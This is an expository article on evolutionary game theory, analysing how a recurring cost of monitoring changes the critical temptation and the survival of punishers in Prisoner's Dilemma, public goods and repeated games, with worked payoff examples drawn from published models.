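# The cost of monitoring and the collapse of cooperation in evolutionary games

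## Temptation, punishment and the two kinds of enforcement cost

Suppose the households of a village share a forest. Each household gains by cutting more wood than its allowance, but all are worse off if most do so. The village fines households that overcut, but for the fine to have any force, somebody must spend an evening a week searching the forest for fresh stumps. This takes the same time however many stumps the walker finds. Even if nobody overcuts for years, the walker gives up an evening every week, while neighbours who keep the rule and stay at home lose no time. Real forest users bear costs like this. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi (2010) used surveys to measure costly monitoring in 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia.

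Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviors spread through a population when its members copy those who do better. Many of its models of cooperation include agents who punish cheats, usually at a cost to themselves, but in many of these models monitoring is free. The question here is how strong a temptation to cheat a cooperative population can withstand when monitoring has a cost every round, and whether some cost is high enough to rule out stable cooperation altogether.

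### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest model of the problem has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward), and two defectors earn P each (the punishment, which is unrelated to the fines discussed below). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (T instead of R) or defects (P instead of S). If both defect for this reason, each earns P, although each would have earned R if both had cooperated.

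Varying all four payoffs at once is awkward, so modellers often fix three of them. Pereda (2018) does this in *On the evolution of cooperation under social pressure in multiplex networks*, setting R = 1 and S = P = 0 so that only T, written b, varies.

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = b | P = 0 |

When b is 1.3, a defector earns 30% more from a cooperating partner than a cooperator does, and the dilemma grows harsher as b rises above 1. A small drawback of the simplification is that, with S equal to P, a player gets the same payoff against a defector whether she cooperates or defects, so defection is advantageous only where there are cooperators to exploit.

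### The public goods game

For groups of more than two, such as the households of a village, the dilemma becomes the public goods game. Each of N players contributes either an amount c or nothing to a common pool. The total is multiplied by a synergy factor r > 1 and shared equally among all N players, including those who contributed nothing.

The gain from defecting follows in three lines. Take one player and suppose that k of the others contribute.

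- If she contributes too, she earns rc(k + 1)/N − c.
- If she does not, she earns rck/N.
- The second minus the first is c − rc/N, or c(1 − r/N).

In any one group, the gain from defecting does not depend on k, the number of others who cooperate, because each unit contributed returns r/N units to the person who gave it. She loses on her own contribution as long as r is smaller than N, but the group as a whole gains from it because r is larger than 1.

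*Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) uses simulations with a group size of N = 5, a multiplication factor of r = 3.8 and a contribution of c = 1. If all five players contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 19 and each player receives 3.8, a net gain of 2.8. If one defects, the pool of 4 becomes 15.2 and each player receives 3.04. The defector keeps all 3.04, while the other four net 2.04 after their contributions. Defecting therefore earns the defector an extra 0.24 and reduces each other player's payoff by 0.76.

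A lower r makes this gain larger, so a low synergy factor acts like a high temptation in the two-player game. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, treat r as the inverse of the strength of the dilemma. The next table shows the correspondence for groups of five with c = 1. The first three values of r come from the simulations in Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*. The last column divides the lone defector's payoff by what each player earns under full cooperation, which puts it on the same scale as b.

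| r | Each player when all contribute | Lone defector | Gain from defecting | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 3.5 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 3.8 | 2.80 | 3.04 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The match with the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma is good only near full cooperation. At r = 3.8, a lone contributor among four defectors earns −0.24 instead of the 0 she would earn in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

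Values of r are also not always comparable between published models. In some, the other N − 1 players divide each contribution, and the contributor gets no share of it. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) and *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) both use this version. The gain from defecting is then c, whatever the value of r. With five players, r = 3 and c = 1, the gain is 1, compared with 0.4 in the standard game.

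### Imitation and the critical temptation

Agents in these models imitate one another rather than calculate a best strategy. Each agent plays its strategy, collects a payoff, and occasionally compares itself with another agent, whose strategy it may copy. The simplest rule for switching is proportional imitation. An agent picks another at random and, if the other earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Otherwise it keeps its own. Pereda uses this rule on a network, where agents compare themselves only with their neighbours. Ishikawa and Fontanari use it in a well-mixed population, where any agent may meet any other.

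Helbing and colleagues let agents make mistakes when copying others. An agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), where Δ is how much more the other agent earned and K is the noise level. At K = 0.5, the value they used, a difference of 0.24 gives a 62% chance that the lower earner copies the higher earner, and a 38% chance that the higher earner copies the lower earner. As K approaches zero, agents copy whoever earned more and never anyone who earned less.

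In these three models agents change strategy only by copying. The simulations start from a mixture of strategies, and a population becomes fully cooperative when its last defector copies a cooperator. It would then stay cooperative at any temptation, because there would be no defector left to copy. Other models, including those of Wang and colleagues and Sigmund and colleagues, add mutation. With some small probability an agent switches to another strategy at random, so defectors keep reappearing. In both cases, whether defection spreads depends on whether defectors earn more or less than the agents who might copy them.

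The critical temptation is the highest temptation at which a population still stays fully cooperative. Below it, a stray defector earns less than the cooperators it is compared with, so defection dies out. Above it, the defector earns more and others copy it, which ends full cooperation and may lead to universal defection or a lasting mixture of strategies. Pereda describes such a threshold for b. In the public goods game, a higher r favors cooperation, so the corresponding threshold is the lowest r at which everyone still contributes.

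With no enforcement and no network, the critical temptation is 1, because a lone defector among cooperators earns b while they earn 1. For the public goods game, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, give the matching rule for a well-mixed population. When players imitate those with higher payoffs, everybody defects if r is below N and everybody cooperates if r is above it. The last row of the table shows this case, where the equivalent b is exactly 1. The rule is exact only for an infinite population. For a population of M agents, Wang and colleagues put the threshold at N(M − 1)/(M − N), which is about 5.2 for groups of five drawn from 100 agents. The threshold is higher in a finite population because a cooperator is never among its own partners and so meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does.

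All this concerns whether a population that already cooperates can keep cooperating. Whether cooperation can start among defectors is a separate question, and the two answers can differ for the same payoffs.

### What punishers pay

Enforcement is meant to raise the critical temptation above 1. In peer punishment, individuals punish defectors directly. A punisher contributes to the pool like any cooperator, then pays a cost, γ, for each defector in the group. Each defector loses a fine, β, for each punisher. According to Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson introduced peer punishers to the literature. The idea spread widely only after the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published experiments in which people punished defectors against their own short-term material interest.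 Published values of β and γ need some care to interpret, because Perc and colleagues divide both by N − 1. Their β is therefore the most a defector can lose to fines in one group, which happens when all the other members are punishers.

In the group of five with r = 3.8, suppose each punisher fines a defector 0.1 at a cost of 0.05 to itself. A lone defector facing four punishers now earns 3.04 − 0.4 = 2.64, and each punisher in that group earns 2.04 − 0.05 = 1.99. The defector still earns the most in its group. In a large well-mixed population, though, most punishers are in groups with no defector and earn 2.8. That is more than the defector earns, so its strategy will tend to disappear.

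In pool punishment, individuals pay into a fund for punishing defectors before anyone knows whether there will be any. Kaiping and colleagues note that payers get no refund if no defector appears. Sigmund and colleagues liken pool punishment to paying towards a police force, and mention small societies that hire an enforcer.

Peer and pool punishment differ most in cost when they succeed in suppressing defection. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment*, set a peer punisher's cost at k(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the group that cooperates and k, the cost of punishing, is 0.2. The cost is 0.1 when half the group defects, 0.02 when a tenth defects, and zero when nobody does. By contrast, in the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a pool punisher earns less than a plain cooperator in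 the same group by exactly the fee, whatever the others do.

Walking the forest is like the fee in this respect. The monitoring cost, ε, is what an agent pays each round to watch others, whether or not anyone defects. Take the group of five again, all of them contributing, and charge each watcher an ε of 0.05. A punisher who can see defectors for free earns 2.8, the same as everyone else. One who has to pay for the watching earns 2.75, and will earn 2.75 in every later round in which nobody cheats. **A punishment cost disappears when everyone cooperates, and a monitoring cost does not.**

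Peer punishment appears to cost little at full cooperation partly because the usual models treat monitoring as free. A punisher has to know who defected before fining anyone, and Botta, Blanco and Schaerer (2024), in *Discipline and punishment in panoptical public goods games*, note that the literature repeatedly assumes flawless monitoring with complete information. Some models do include a monitoring cost. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a player who uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating the partner's last move, incurs a cost of 0.25 for monitoring the partner. Pereda uses a network model in which being watched lowers an agent's temptation, and vigilance has a cost in every generation, set as a fraction of R.

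The two kinds of cost are a little less distinct in practice than in their definitions. Agents make mistakes, so even a cooperative population produces occasional defections to punish. Shin and colleagues let cooperators defect by accident 2% of the time. With a punishment cost of 0.2, a punisher therefore bears a cost of about 0.004 even when every agent intends to cooperate. Members can also share a standing cost. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, a sanctioning institution has a fixed cost, and once enough punishers have joined to cover it, each additional one reduces the others' share, but together they must still cover the same total every round.

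### Second-order free riders

A second-order free rider cooperates but leaves monitoring or punishment to others. In a shared forest, this is the neighbour who cuts only her allowance but never takes a turn on patrol. She enjoys the same protected forest as the neighbours who patrol, without spending the time, so in a population that imitates success, others will tend to copy her rather than them. Sigmund and colleagues attribute this problem to the sanctioning system itself being a public good, with its own temptation not to contribute.

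How fast this undermines enforcement depends on which cost the punishers bear. If monitoring is free, punishers and second-order free riders earn exactly the same once the defectors are gone. Which of the two gets copied is then a matter of chance, so the share of punishers drifts until, perhaps after a long time, it is low enough for a defector to profit. With a monitoring cost, free riders earn ε more than punishers in every round, so punishers tend to become rarer even when there are no defectors. The only thing in the punishers' favour is that defectors may return once too few punishers are left.

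The obvious remedy is to also fine cooperators who don't pay for punishment. This is easier with a standing cost, because a fund has a list of who paid. With peer punishment, when everyone contributes, nobody can tell a punisher from a cooperator who would never punish, since neither has had occasion to act. Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore fine cooperators who skip the payment, at some fraction of the defectors' fine. Fining by individuals also leads to what Sigmund and colleagues describe as an infinite regress, in which those who punish cheats but not free riders become third-order free riders, whom someone would also have to punish.

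## Theory of one-shot games: how each cost moves the critical temptation

Second-order free riders complicate the arithmetic, so the model leaves them out at first. In a large, well-mixed population, agents meet in pairs, play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and never meet again. Some agents always defect. The others, monitors, cooperate, incur a cost ε to watch their partner, and take a fine of β from a partner who defects, at a cost of γ.

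| Payoff to the row player | Partner is a monitor | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | R − ε | S − ε − γ |
| Defector | T − β | P |

### Resisting a rare defector

Suppose nearly everyone is a monitor and one defector appears. Almost every partner is then a monitor, so monitors earn R − ε and the defector earns T − β. Defection fails to spread as long as R − ε is the larger of the two, which means

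T < R + β − ε.

The right-hand side is the critical temptation. Each unit of monitoring cost lowers it by one unit, and each unit of fine raises it by one. The punishment cost γ does not appear, because a monitor in such a population almost never meets anyone to punish.

With R = 1 and a fine of 1, the critical temptation is 2 if monitoring is free and 1.75 if it costs 0.25. At a cost of 1 it falls to 1, the same as with no enforcement. Monitoring therefore stops protecting cooperation once it costs as much as the fine.

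A heavy enough fine can also keep a population cooperating when everyone would be better off if all defected. With a fine of 2 and a monitoring cost of 1.2, the critical temptation is 1.8, so full cooperation is stable at b = 1.5. Every monitor then earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, whereas everyone would earn 0 in a population of defectors.

The public goods game works the same way, except that a lone defector now pays a fine to each of the N − 1 monitors in its group. It earns rc(N − 1)/N − β(N − 1), against rc − c − ε for monitors in groups without a defector. Full cooperation holds when

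β(N − 1) > c(1 − r/N) + ε.

For everyone to keep contributing, the fines on a defector must at least equal the gain from defecting plus the monitoring cost ε. In the group of five with r = 3.8, c = 1 and a fine of 0.1 from each monitor, the fines add up to 0.4 and the gain from defecting is 0.24, so ε can be at most 0.16. With the same c and fines, the lowest synergy factor r at which everyone still contributes is 3 + 5ε, which is 3 at ε = 0, 3.25 at ε = 0.05 and 3.8 at ε = 0.16.

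### The share of enforcers that cooperation needs

The punishment cost matters when defectors are common. Let x be the share of monitors, and set R = 1 and S = P = 0. A monitor earns x − γ(1 − x) − ε on average, and a defector earns x(b − β). The two are equal when

x = (γ + ε)/(1 − b + β + γ).

Monitors earn more than defectors and spread if their share of the population is above a threshold. Below it, defectors earn more and spread. If punishing is the only cost, the threshold is γ/(1 − b + β + γ). If watching is the only cost, it is ε/(1 − b + β). The next table gives both thresholds for b = 1.5 and a fine of 1.

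| Size of the cost | Share needed, punishment cost | Critical temptation | Share needed, monitoring cost | Critical temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17% | 2.00 | 20% | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 2.00 | 50% | 1.75 |
| 0.40 | 44% | 2.00 | 80% | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 | no share is enough | 1.50 |
| 1.00 | 67% | 2.00 | no share is enough | 1.00 |

A punishment cost can raise the required share of punishers close to 100%, but never to 100%. At γ = 10 the required share is 95%, so a population of only punishers would still resist a defector. A monitoring cost of 0.5, however, removes the cooperative state at this temptation.

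The required share of cooperators also determines how large a shock cooperation can survive. Suppose 60% of a fully cooperative population switches to defecting. The remaining 40% can restore cooperation if punishing costs 0.25, but not if monitoring costs 0.25. If both cost 0.25, the required share is two thirds.

In the public goods game the corresponding share is [c(1 − r/N) + ε + γ(N − 1)]/[(N − 1)(β + γ)]. With the group of five above and a punishment cost of 0.05, 73% of the population must be enforcers when monitoring is free, and 82% when it costs 0.05. With shares this high, it is unclear how enforcement could start among defectors, and several of the remedies below partly address this problem. The required share is smaller if enforcers mostly meet each other, as happens when agents play only with their neighbours.

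### Cooperators who do not monitor

We now add back the second-order free riders, or plain cooperators. They meet the same partners as monitors and receive the same payoffs from them, but a monitor also pays ε, plus γ for each defector it fines. If z is the share of defectors, a plain cooperator earns ε + γz more than a monitor. When monitoring is the only cost, the difference is ε whatever the others do.

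One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more against every possible mix of opponents. Plain cooperation strictly dominates monitoring for any monitoring cost ε above zero. The temptation cancels out when their payoffs are compared, so monitors die out at any temptation. Monitoring only occasionally lowers the average cost, but not to zero, and a fee to a punishment fund has the same effect unless the fund also fines those who do not pay.

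In a very large population, proportional imitation follows the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The ratio of monitors to plain cooperators therefore shrinks at the rate ε. Defection becomes profitable when monitors make up less than (b − 1)/β of the cooperators, which is half of them when b = 1.5 and the fine β is 1. Starting from 99% monitors, the population reaches that point after about 18 units of time if ε is 0.25, and after about 92 if ε is 0.05. A lower temptation also delays defection. At b = 1.1, monitors can fall to a tenth of the cooperators before defection becomes profitable, which takes about 136 units at ε = 0.05.

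Once defectors return, monitors still lose ground to plain cooperators, so the population ends in universal defection. The condition T < R + β − ε is therefore only a condition for resisting defectors. If plain cooperators can also appear, cooperation eventually collapses at any temptation above 1, however small the monitoring cost.

When punishing is the only cost, punishers earn γz less than other cooperators, where z is the share of defectors. This difference is zero once defectors are gone, so only chance then changes the mixture of punishers and other cooperators. New defectors cannot invade as long as punishers make up more than (b − 1)/β of the cooperators.

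In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) calculated how far chance undermines punishers in a public goods game with 100 agents, groups of five, r = 3, c = 1, a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.3. A single plain cooperator among 99 punishers takes over the population with probability 0.01, the same as by pure luck. A single defector among plain cooperators takes over with probability 0.08. The population very rarely leaves universal defection, so when mutations are rare it spends practically all its time there, even if it starts with punishers only. Punishers prevail at high mutation rates. Hauert and colleagues attribute this to the constant supply of new defectors to punish, which keeps plain cooperators from undermining the punishers.

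The dominance argument against monitors depends on four assumptions: nobody penalises an agent for not monitoring, all agents belong to one population, everyone has to play, and an agent's monitoring doesn't affect how its partners behave. Each remedy theorists have proposed drops at least one of these assumptions.

### Fining those who do not watch

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes the most direct remedy, from a 1992 model by Boyd and Richerson, in which punishers fine both free riders and cooperators who fail to punish.

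Suppose each monitor can see whether its partner is monitoring, and takes a second fine, β′, from a partner who is not. In a population of monitors, a plain cooperator earns R − β′ and a monitor earns R − ε, so plain cooperators cannot spread if β′ is larger than ε. A defector then does best by still monitoring, which earns T − β − ε. This is less than R − ε as long as T is below R + β. The monitoring cost cancels, so the critical temptation is R + β, the same as when monitoring is free.

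All this requires that players can see who monitors. That may be realistic for forest patrols, since neighbours can notice who turned out, but a readiness to punish is harder to see. In Fowler's (2005) model, punishers fine contributors who do not punish. Hauert and colleagues object that these fines occur even when there are no defectors, and so no sign of who would punish. When they allowed such fines only in groups that contained a defector, the fines made hardly any difference. With rare mutations, punishers, plain cooperators and defectors seldom exist at the same time, so punishers almost never see a cooperator fail to punish. Hauert and colleagues also noted in 2007 that experimental evidence of people punishing non-punishers seemed to be lacking.

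Another objection is that the fines can enforce any behaviour. Boyd and Richerson themselves found that punishment of this kind can stabilise behaviour whether or not it is cooperative. The condition β′ > ε compares a fine with the cost of obeying a rule, so it can hold whether or not the rule does any good. The review *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment and reputation can keep in place. According to the review, competition between groups has to select the norms that benefit a group from all those that punishment could sustain.

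### Competition between groups

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson built that competition into a model in 2003, and Shin and colleagues later rebuilt it. The model has 128 groups, one starting with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. Members mostly imitate successful members of their own group and occasionally someone from another. In each period, a group has a 1.5% chance of a contest with another group. The group with more cooperators is more likely to win, and the winner takes over the loser.

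Contests between groups help punishers because their disadvantage is so small. In a group without punishers, a defector earns 0.2 more than a contributor, and contests would have to outweigh that difference. In a group where everyone means to cooperate, a punisher earns only about 0.004 less than a contributor, because it punishes accidental defections. Even infrequent contests can make up for that.

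A monitoring cost makes punishers decline much faster relative to contributors. In this model an agent copies another with a probability equal to the other's share of their combined payoffs, which are about 1.3 each under full cooperation. Ignoring mutation and contact with other groups, a payoff disadvantage of 0.004 for punishers halves their ratio to contributors in about 450 periods. Adding a monitoring cost of 0.05 cuts this to about 33 periods, too short a time for many groups to have had a single contest. The contests also favour the group with more cooperators, whether or not those cooperators punish, so a group of contributors who never punish does as well as a group of punishers until defectors get in.

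In all of Shin and colleagues' runs, the punisher's cost fell as the number of defectors fell, so they did not test a cost of this kind. They varied the rate of mixing between groups, the mutation rate and the size of the fine. Less mixing and fewer mutations both raised cooperation, while a smaller fine lowered it.

Conformism can also keep punishment in place, but a monitoring cost makes this harder. Hauert and colleagues mention models in which agents prefer to copy whatever is common. Once most people punish, the pull of the majority has to outweigh only the punishers' shortfall in payoff, which is slight under a punishment cost but at least ε under a monitoring cost.

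### Letting agents stay out

Neither group contests nor conformism helps a lone punisher among defectors much. Hauert and colleagues address this by adding a fourth strategy, the nonparticipant, who neither contributes to the public good nor receives any of it and earns a fixed income of 1. They compare nonparticipation to gathering mushrooms while others hunt together. The fixed income is more than the 0 that defectors earn among themselves but less than the 2 that each member of a fully contributing group earns.

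The option to stay out sets off a cycle. Nonparticipants outcompete defectors who have nobody left to exploit. When most agents stay out, the few who play do so in small groups, where the dilemma disappears. With r = 3, a contributor in a group of two gets back 1.5 for every 1 she puts in, so she gains by contributing even if the other member defects. Contributors then spread, groups grow, and defecting gives the higher payoff again. Without punishers, the population repeats this cycle, spending 39% of its time with cooperators, 13% with defectors and 48% with nonparticipants. With punishers, nonparticipants sometimes give way to punishers, whom plain cooperators can displace only by chance. In the long run, punishers make up 72% of the population, plain cooperators 14%, nonparticipants 9% and defectors 5%. In the compulsory game with the same values, defectors made up 100%.

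The published takeover probabilities allow a rough estimate of how a monitoring cost would affect these punishers. The estimate assumes that an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to 0.751 + 0.249 times its payoff, the usual form of the updating rule at the selection strength that Hauert and colleagues used. With no monitoring cost, it reproduces their 72% share for punishers to within a point. If monitoring costs punishers 0.1 in every game, a lone plain cooperator takes over from them with probability 0.023 instead of 0.010, and the punishers' long-run share falls to about half. At a cost of 0.3, the probability is 0.060 and the share about a quarter. Both shares are slightly too high, because they ignore the harm that the cost does to punishers when they first appear among nonparticipants. Punishers and plain cooperators together still make up around three quarters of the population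 at a cost of 0.1 and two thirds at 0.3, down from 86% with no cost. The remedy therefore weakens gradually as the monitoring cost rises, without collapsing at any particular cost. But it works by making cooperation return often, and it doesn't make a cooperative population safe even when monitoring is free.

The main objection is to the assumption that players can opt out. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, remarks that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. It must be possible to keep outsiders from using the good, or they must at least choose not to use it, and staying out must yield a higher payoff than defecting among defectors. Hauert and colleagues themselves give the climate as a case where nobody can opt out. When they let punishers fine nonparticipants too, the punishers' share fell from 72% to 40%.

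Shin and colleagues combined the exit with group contests in a model where a contributor earns between 0.8, when nobody else contributes, and 1.3, when everybody does. An outside income between 0.8 and 1.0 raised cooperation in groups of 80 to 120 members, with the best result at 0.95, and a higher income sharply reduced it. In groups of 20 to 60, no outside income helped. They speculate that behaviour spreads more slowly inside large groups, so that groups stay different enough for contests between them to matter.

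### Punishment that changes what others do

In all the models so far, a fined defector keeps defecting until it copies someone else. If it instead starts cooperating to avoid the next fine, the punisher may recover the cost of punishing. This is no longer strictly a one-shot game, because the same group must play at least a few rounds together, but its members need not have met before.

Krasnow and colleagues report that in a model from Boyd and Richerson (1992), punishers, plain cooperators and free riders could all persist together, provided that the cooperation a punisher induced was worth more to her than the cost of punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers in such arrangements can increase at first but cannot get beyond a modest frequency, because cooperators who do not punish exploit them.

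Roberts is more optimistic about the frequency of punishers. He calculates that if one punisher is enough to make a defector cooperate, the share of punishers settles at 1 minus the ratio of the punisher's cost to the benefit it gets back. With a typical laboratory fine of 3 for a cost of 1, and a return to the punisher of 3, the share is two thirds. A monitoring cost ε is added to the punisher's cost, so the share would fall to a half at ε = 0.5 and to zero once the two costs together reached 3. Some monitors can therefore survive a monitoring cost, because each gains something by watching that it would not get if nobody watched.

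*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 strangers who stay together for 25 rounds on average. Before the first round, punishers incur a cost to signal that they are willing to punish. Each of them punishes only if at least τ others have signalled, where τ is a fixed threshold. If too few signal, no one punishes and the signal is their only cost. The total cost of punishing a defector also falls as more punishers take part. A lone punisher would bear a cost of 0.015, while four would bear about 0.0009 each, or about a quarter as much in total.

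Punishers gain from this only in groups with exactly τ + 1 of them. If one of them stopped punishing, all punishment would end and so would cooperation, so each has a reason to continue. In groups with more punishers than that, any one of them would do better not to punish, and in groups with fewer, they give up payoff to signal and get nothing in return. The population settles at a mix of punishers and non-punishers where these gains and losses balance. When Boyd and his colleagues added agents who cooperate under threat but never punish, these agents replaced the original non-punishers, and the share of punishers stayed about the same.

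The signal is a kind of standing cost, since a punisher pays it whether or not anyone defects, but it is paid only once. Spread over 25 rounds, it comes to 6% of the cost of cooperating per round. Observing who defected is free. If observing had a cost in every round, that cost would have to be covered by what a punisher gains in groups at the threshold. With τ = 3, the chance that exactly three of the 17 others are punishers is at most about a quarter. If the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost c, a member of a cooperating group nets c per round, so the monitoring cost could be at most about a quarter of c per round. If the benefit is four times the cost, the limit is about three quarters of c. Both figures ignore errors and the other costs, so the true limits are lower.

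Cooperation still has trouble starting, because a population without punishers is also stable. Boyd and his colleagues found that punishers could invade it if cooperation was worth four times its cost, τ was between 1 and 3, and group members were slightly related (0.07, a value taken from data on foragers). If cooperation was worth only twice its cost, punishers could not invade.

Roberts objects that people who can agree to punish could simply agree to cooperate, making punishment redundant. He seems to overlook that anyone who breaks an agreement to cooperate gains by it, whereas a punisher who leaves a group at the threshold loses the cooperation it was sustaining. García and Traulsen (2019) raise a more serious problem in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. They allowed every possible strategy, including those that punish cooperators,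 and found that coordinated punishment could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic strategies limited how long it lasted.

### Returns that depend on who is in the group

Monitoring may also benefit the group directly. A villager who walks the forest looking for stumps may notice a fire or a diseased tree, which increases everyone's share of wood. Wang and colleagues model such benefits in a general way, by letting the synergy factor of a public goods game depend on how many group members are plain cooperators and how many are punishers.

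They find that most of this detail has no effect on the long-run averages. If mutations are rare and payoffs influence copying only weakly, the abundance of each strategy depends only on the synergy factor at full cooperation and at full punishment. A higher return at full cooperation favours cooperation, and a higher return at full punishment favours punishers. This is because the gains from replacing members with punishers one at a time add up to the difference between the two end points, however that difference is divided among the steps.

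Their punishers pay only for each defector they fine, but the same calculation works with a monitoring cost. In a large population of only punishers and plain cooperators, where everyone contributes, punishers do better if c(r₂ − r₁)/N is larger than the monitoring cost ε. Here r₁ is the synergy factor when nobody punishes and r₂ the factor when everybody does. The left-hand side is the amount that each additional punisher adds to its own payoff, on average. In groups of five with c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the synergy factor has to rise by at least 0.25, or 0.26 in a population of 100.

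This openly avoids the dominance argument by making monitoring productive for the person who does it. The condition is demanding because a monitor must recover its whole cost from its equal share of the benefit. If monitoring adds 0.1 to the synergy factor of a group of five, each member gains 0.1 and the group gains 0.5. If monitoring cost 0.2, nobody would do it, although the group's total gain would exceed the cost. Weak selection also limits the result, because a strategy counts as favoured if it is more common than chance alone would make it, even if the population is far from staying fully cooperative.

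### Keeping some defectors

*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) includes a cost that behaves like ε. Agents meet in random pairs, and one of the two can help the other at a cost to itself. Each agent has a public reputation, Good or Bad. Strong reciprocators help Good partners and fine Bad ones. Integrated strong reciprocators do the same, except that after receiving help they help their next partner regardless of reputation. Because both strategies take attention and memory, they have a small complexity cost, d, which unconditional cooperators and defectors do not have.

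With ordinary strong reciprocity, any such cost causes the reciprocators to die out. Once defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators have a Good reputation and earn d more than the reciprocators. This is the same dominance argument applied to a game with reputations.

Integrated reciprocators survive a modest d because they never eliminate the defectors, and the population settles into a stable mixture of the two. An unconditional cooperator who enters this mixture soon helps a defector with a Bad reputation. Under the model's norm, this gives the cooperator a Bad reputation too, and the reciprocators start to fine it. Sasaki and Uchida describe the defectors as evolutionary shields, since their presence exposes cooperators who don't discriminate between partners to fines. They also find that fines raise the average payoff if help is valuable enough and fines are efficient enough.

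This mixture falls short of full cooperation, so it does not raise the critical temptation as defined here. Without fines, and ignoring d, the share of defectors is c/(v − c), where c is the cost of helping and v is the value of help to the recipient. If help is worth five times its cost, a quarter of the population defects. Fines reduce that share but do not eliminate it, and the reciprocators continue to bear the cost of imposing them. Universal defection is also stable, so the population reaches the mixture only if it starts with enough reciprocators. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation and judges it without error. Errors would matter a good deal, since a reciprocator with an undeserved Bad reputation would bear both the complexity cost and the fines.

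## Theory of repeated games: paying to learn what a partner did

In the one-shot models, an agent that watches its partner learns nothing it can use later, because the two never meet again. When the same two agents play many rounds, each can use what the other did last time to choose its next move. Watching then protects the watcher as well as deterring the partner, so an agent has its own reason to accept the cost.

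The best-known strategy that relies on knowing what a partner did is tit-for-tat, which won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer strategies. Its players repeat their partner's last move, so they have to know that move in every round. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) point out in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* that learning what a partner did often takes effort. For example, a customer who pays by card has to spend time checking that the shop charged the right amount.

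### Tit-for-tat with a monitoring cost

Let each pair play n rounds on average, set P = 0, and average all payoffs over the rounds. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn R − ε each. An unconditional defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns T in the first round and nothing afterwards, which is T/n per round. Unconditional defectors therefore cannot spread as long as

T < n(R − ε).

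With R = 1 and n = 50, the critical temptation is 50 if monitoring is free, 37.5 if it costs 0.25 a round, and 5 if it costs 0.9. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* covers temptations only up to 2, so on this measure a monitoring cost hardly matters in a long relationship.

Tit-for-tat is more vulnerable to an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating than to one that always defects. The alternating agent never looks at its partner's moves, and it earns T in one round and S in the next, or about (T + S)/2 per round. Tit-for-tat resists it only if T < 2(R − ε) − S. At ε = 0.25, T must be below 2.5 if S = −1 and below 1.5 if S = 0. The second limit is much closer to the values of T that modellers study.

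The cost also makes it harder for cooperation to start. Among unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population is above (ε − S/n)/(R − (S + T)/n). With T = 2, S = −1 and n = 50, this threshold is 2% when monitoring is free and 28% when it costs 0.25.

Tit-for-tat is mainly vulnerable to unconditional cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn R while tit-for-tat players earn R − ε, so unconditional cooperators gradually displace them. Once tit-for-tat players make up less than about half of the population (at T = 2), unconditional defectors earn more than unconditional cooperators and take over.

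This argument, which resembles the dominance argument against one-shot monitors, holds in full only if S = P. When S is below P, an unconditional cooperator receives S in every round against a defector, while a tit-for-tat player receives it only once. With S = −1 and ε = 0.25, tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation whenever more than about 26% of the population defects. This benefit is absent from the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, where S = P = 0.

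### How often each strategy prevails

In a population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, each strategy can displace another, so the useful measure is how much of the time each one prevails. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* calculates this for 100 agents who copy one another by the noisy rule described earlier. The noise level K is 10, so differences in payoff only weakly influence each decision to copy.

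As in the model of Hauert and colleagues when mutations are rare, the population nearly always uses a single strategy, so the calculation only has to track which one. A single unconditional cooperator among 99 tit-for-tat players takes over with probability 1% if monitoring is free, the same as by random drift alone, and 2.7% if monitoring costs 0.25. These probabilities, calculated for every pair of strategies, determine the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

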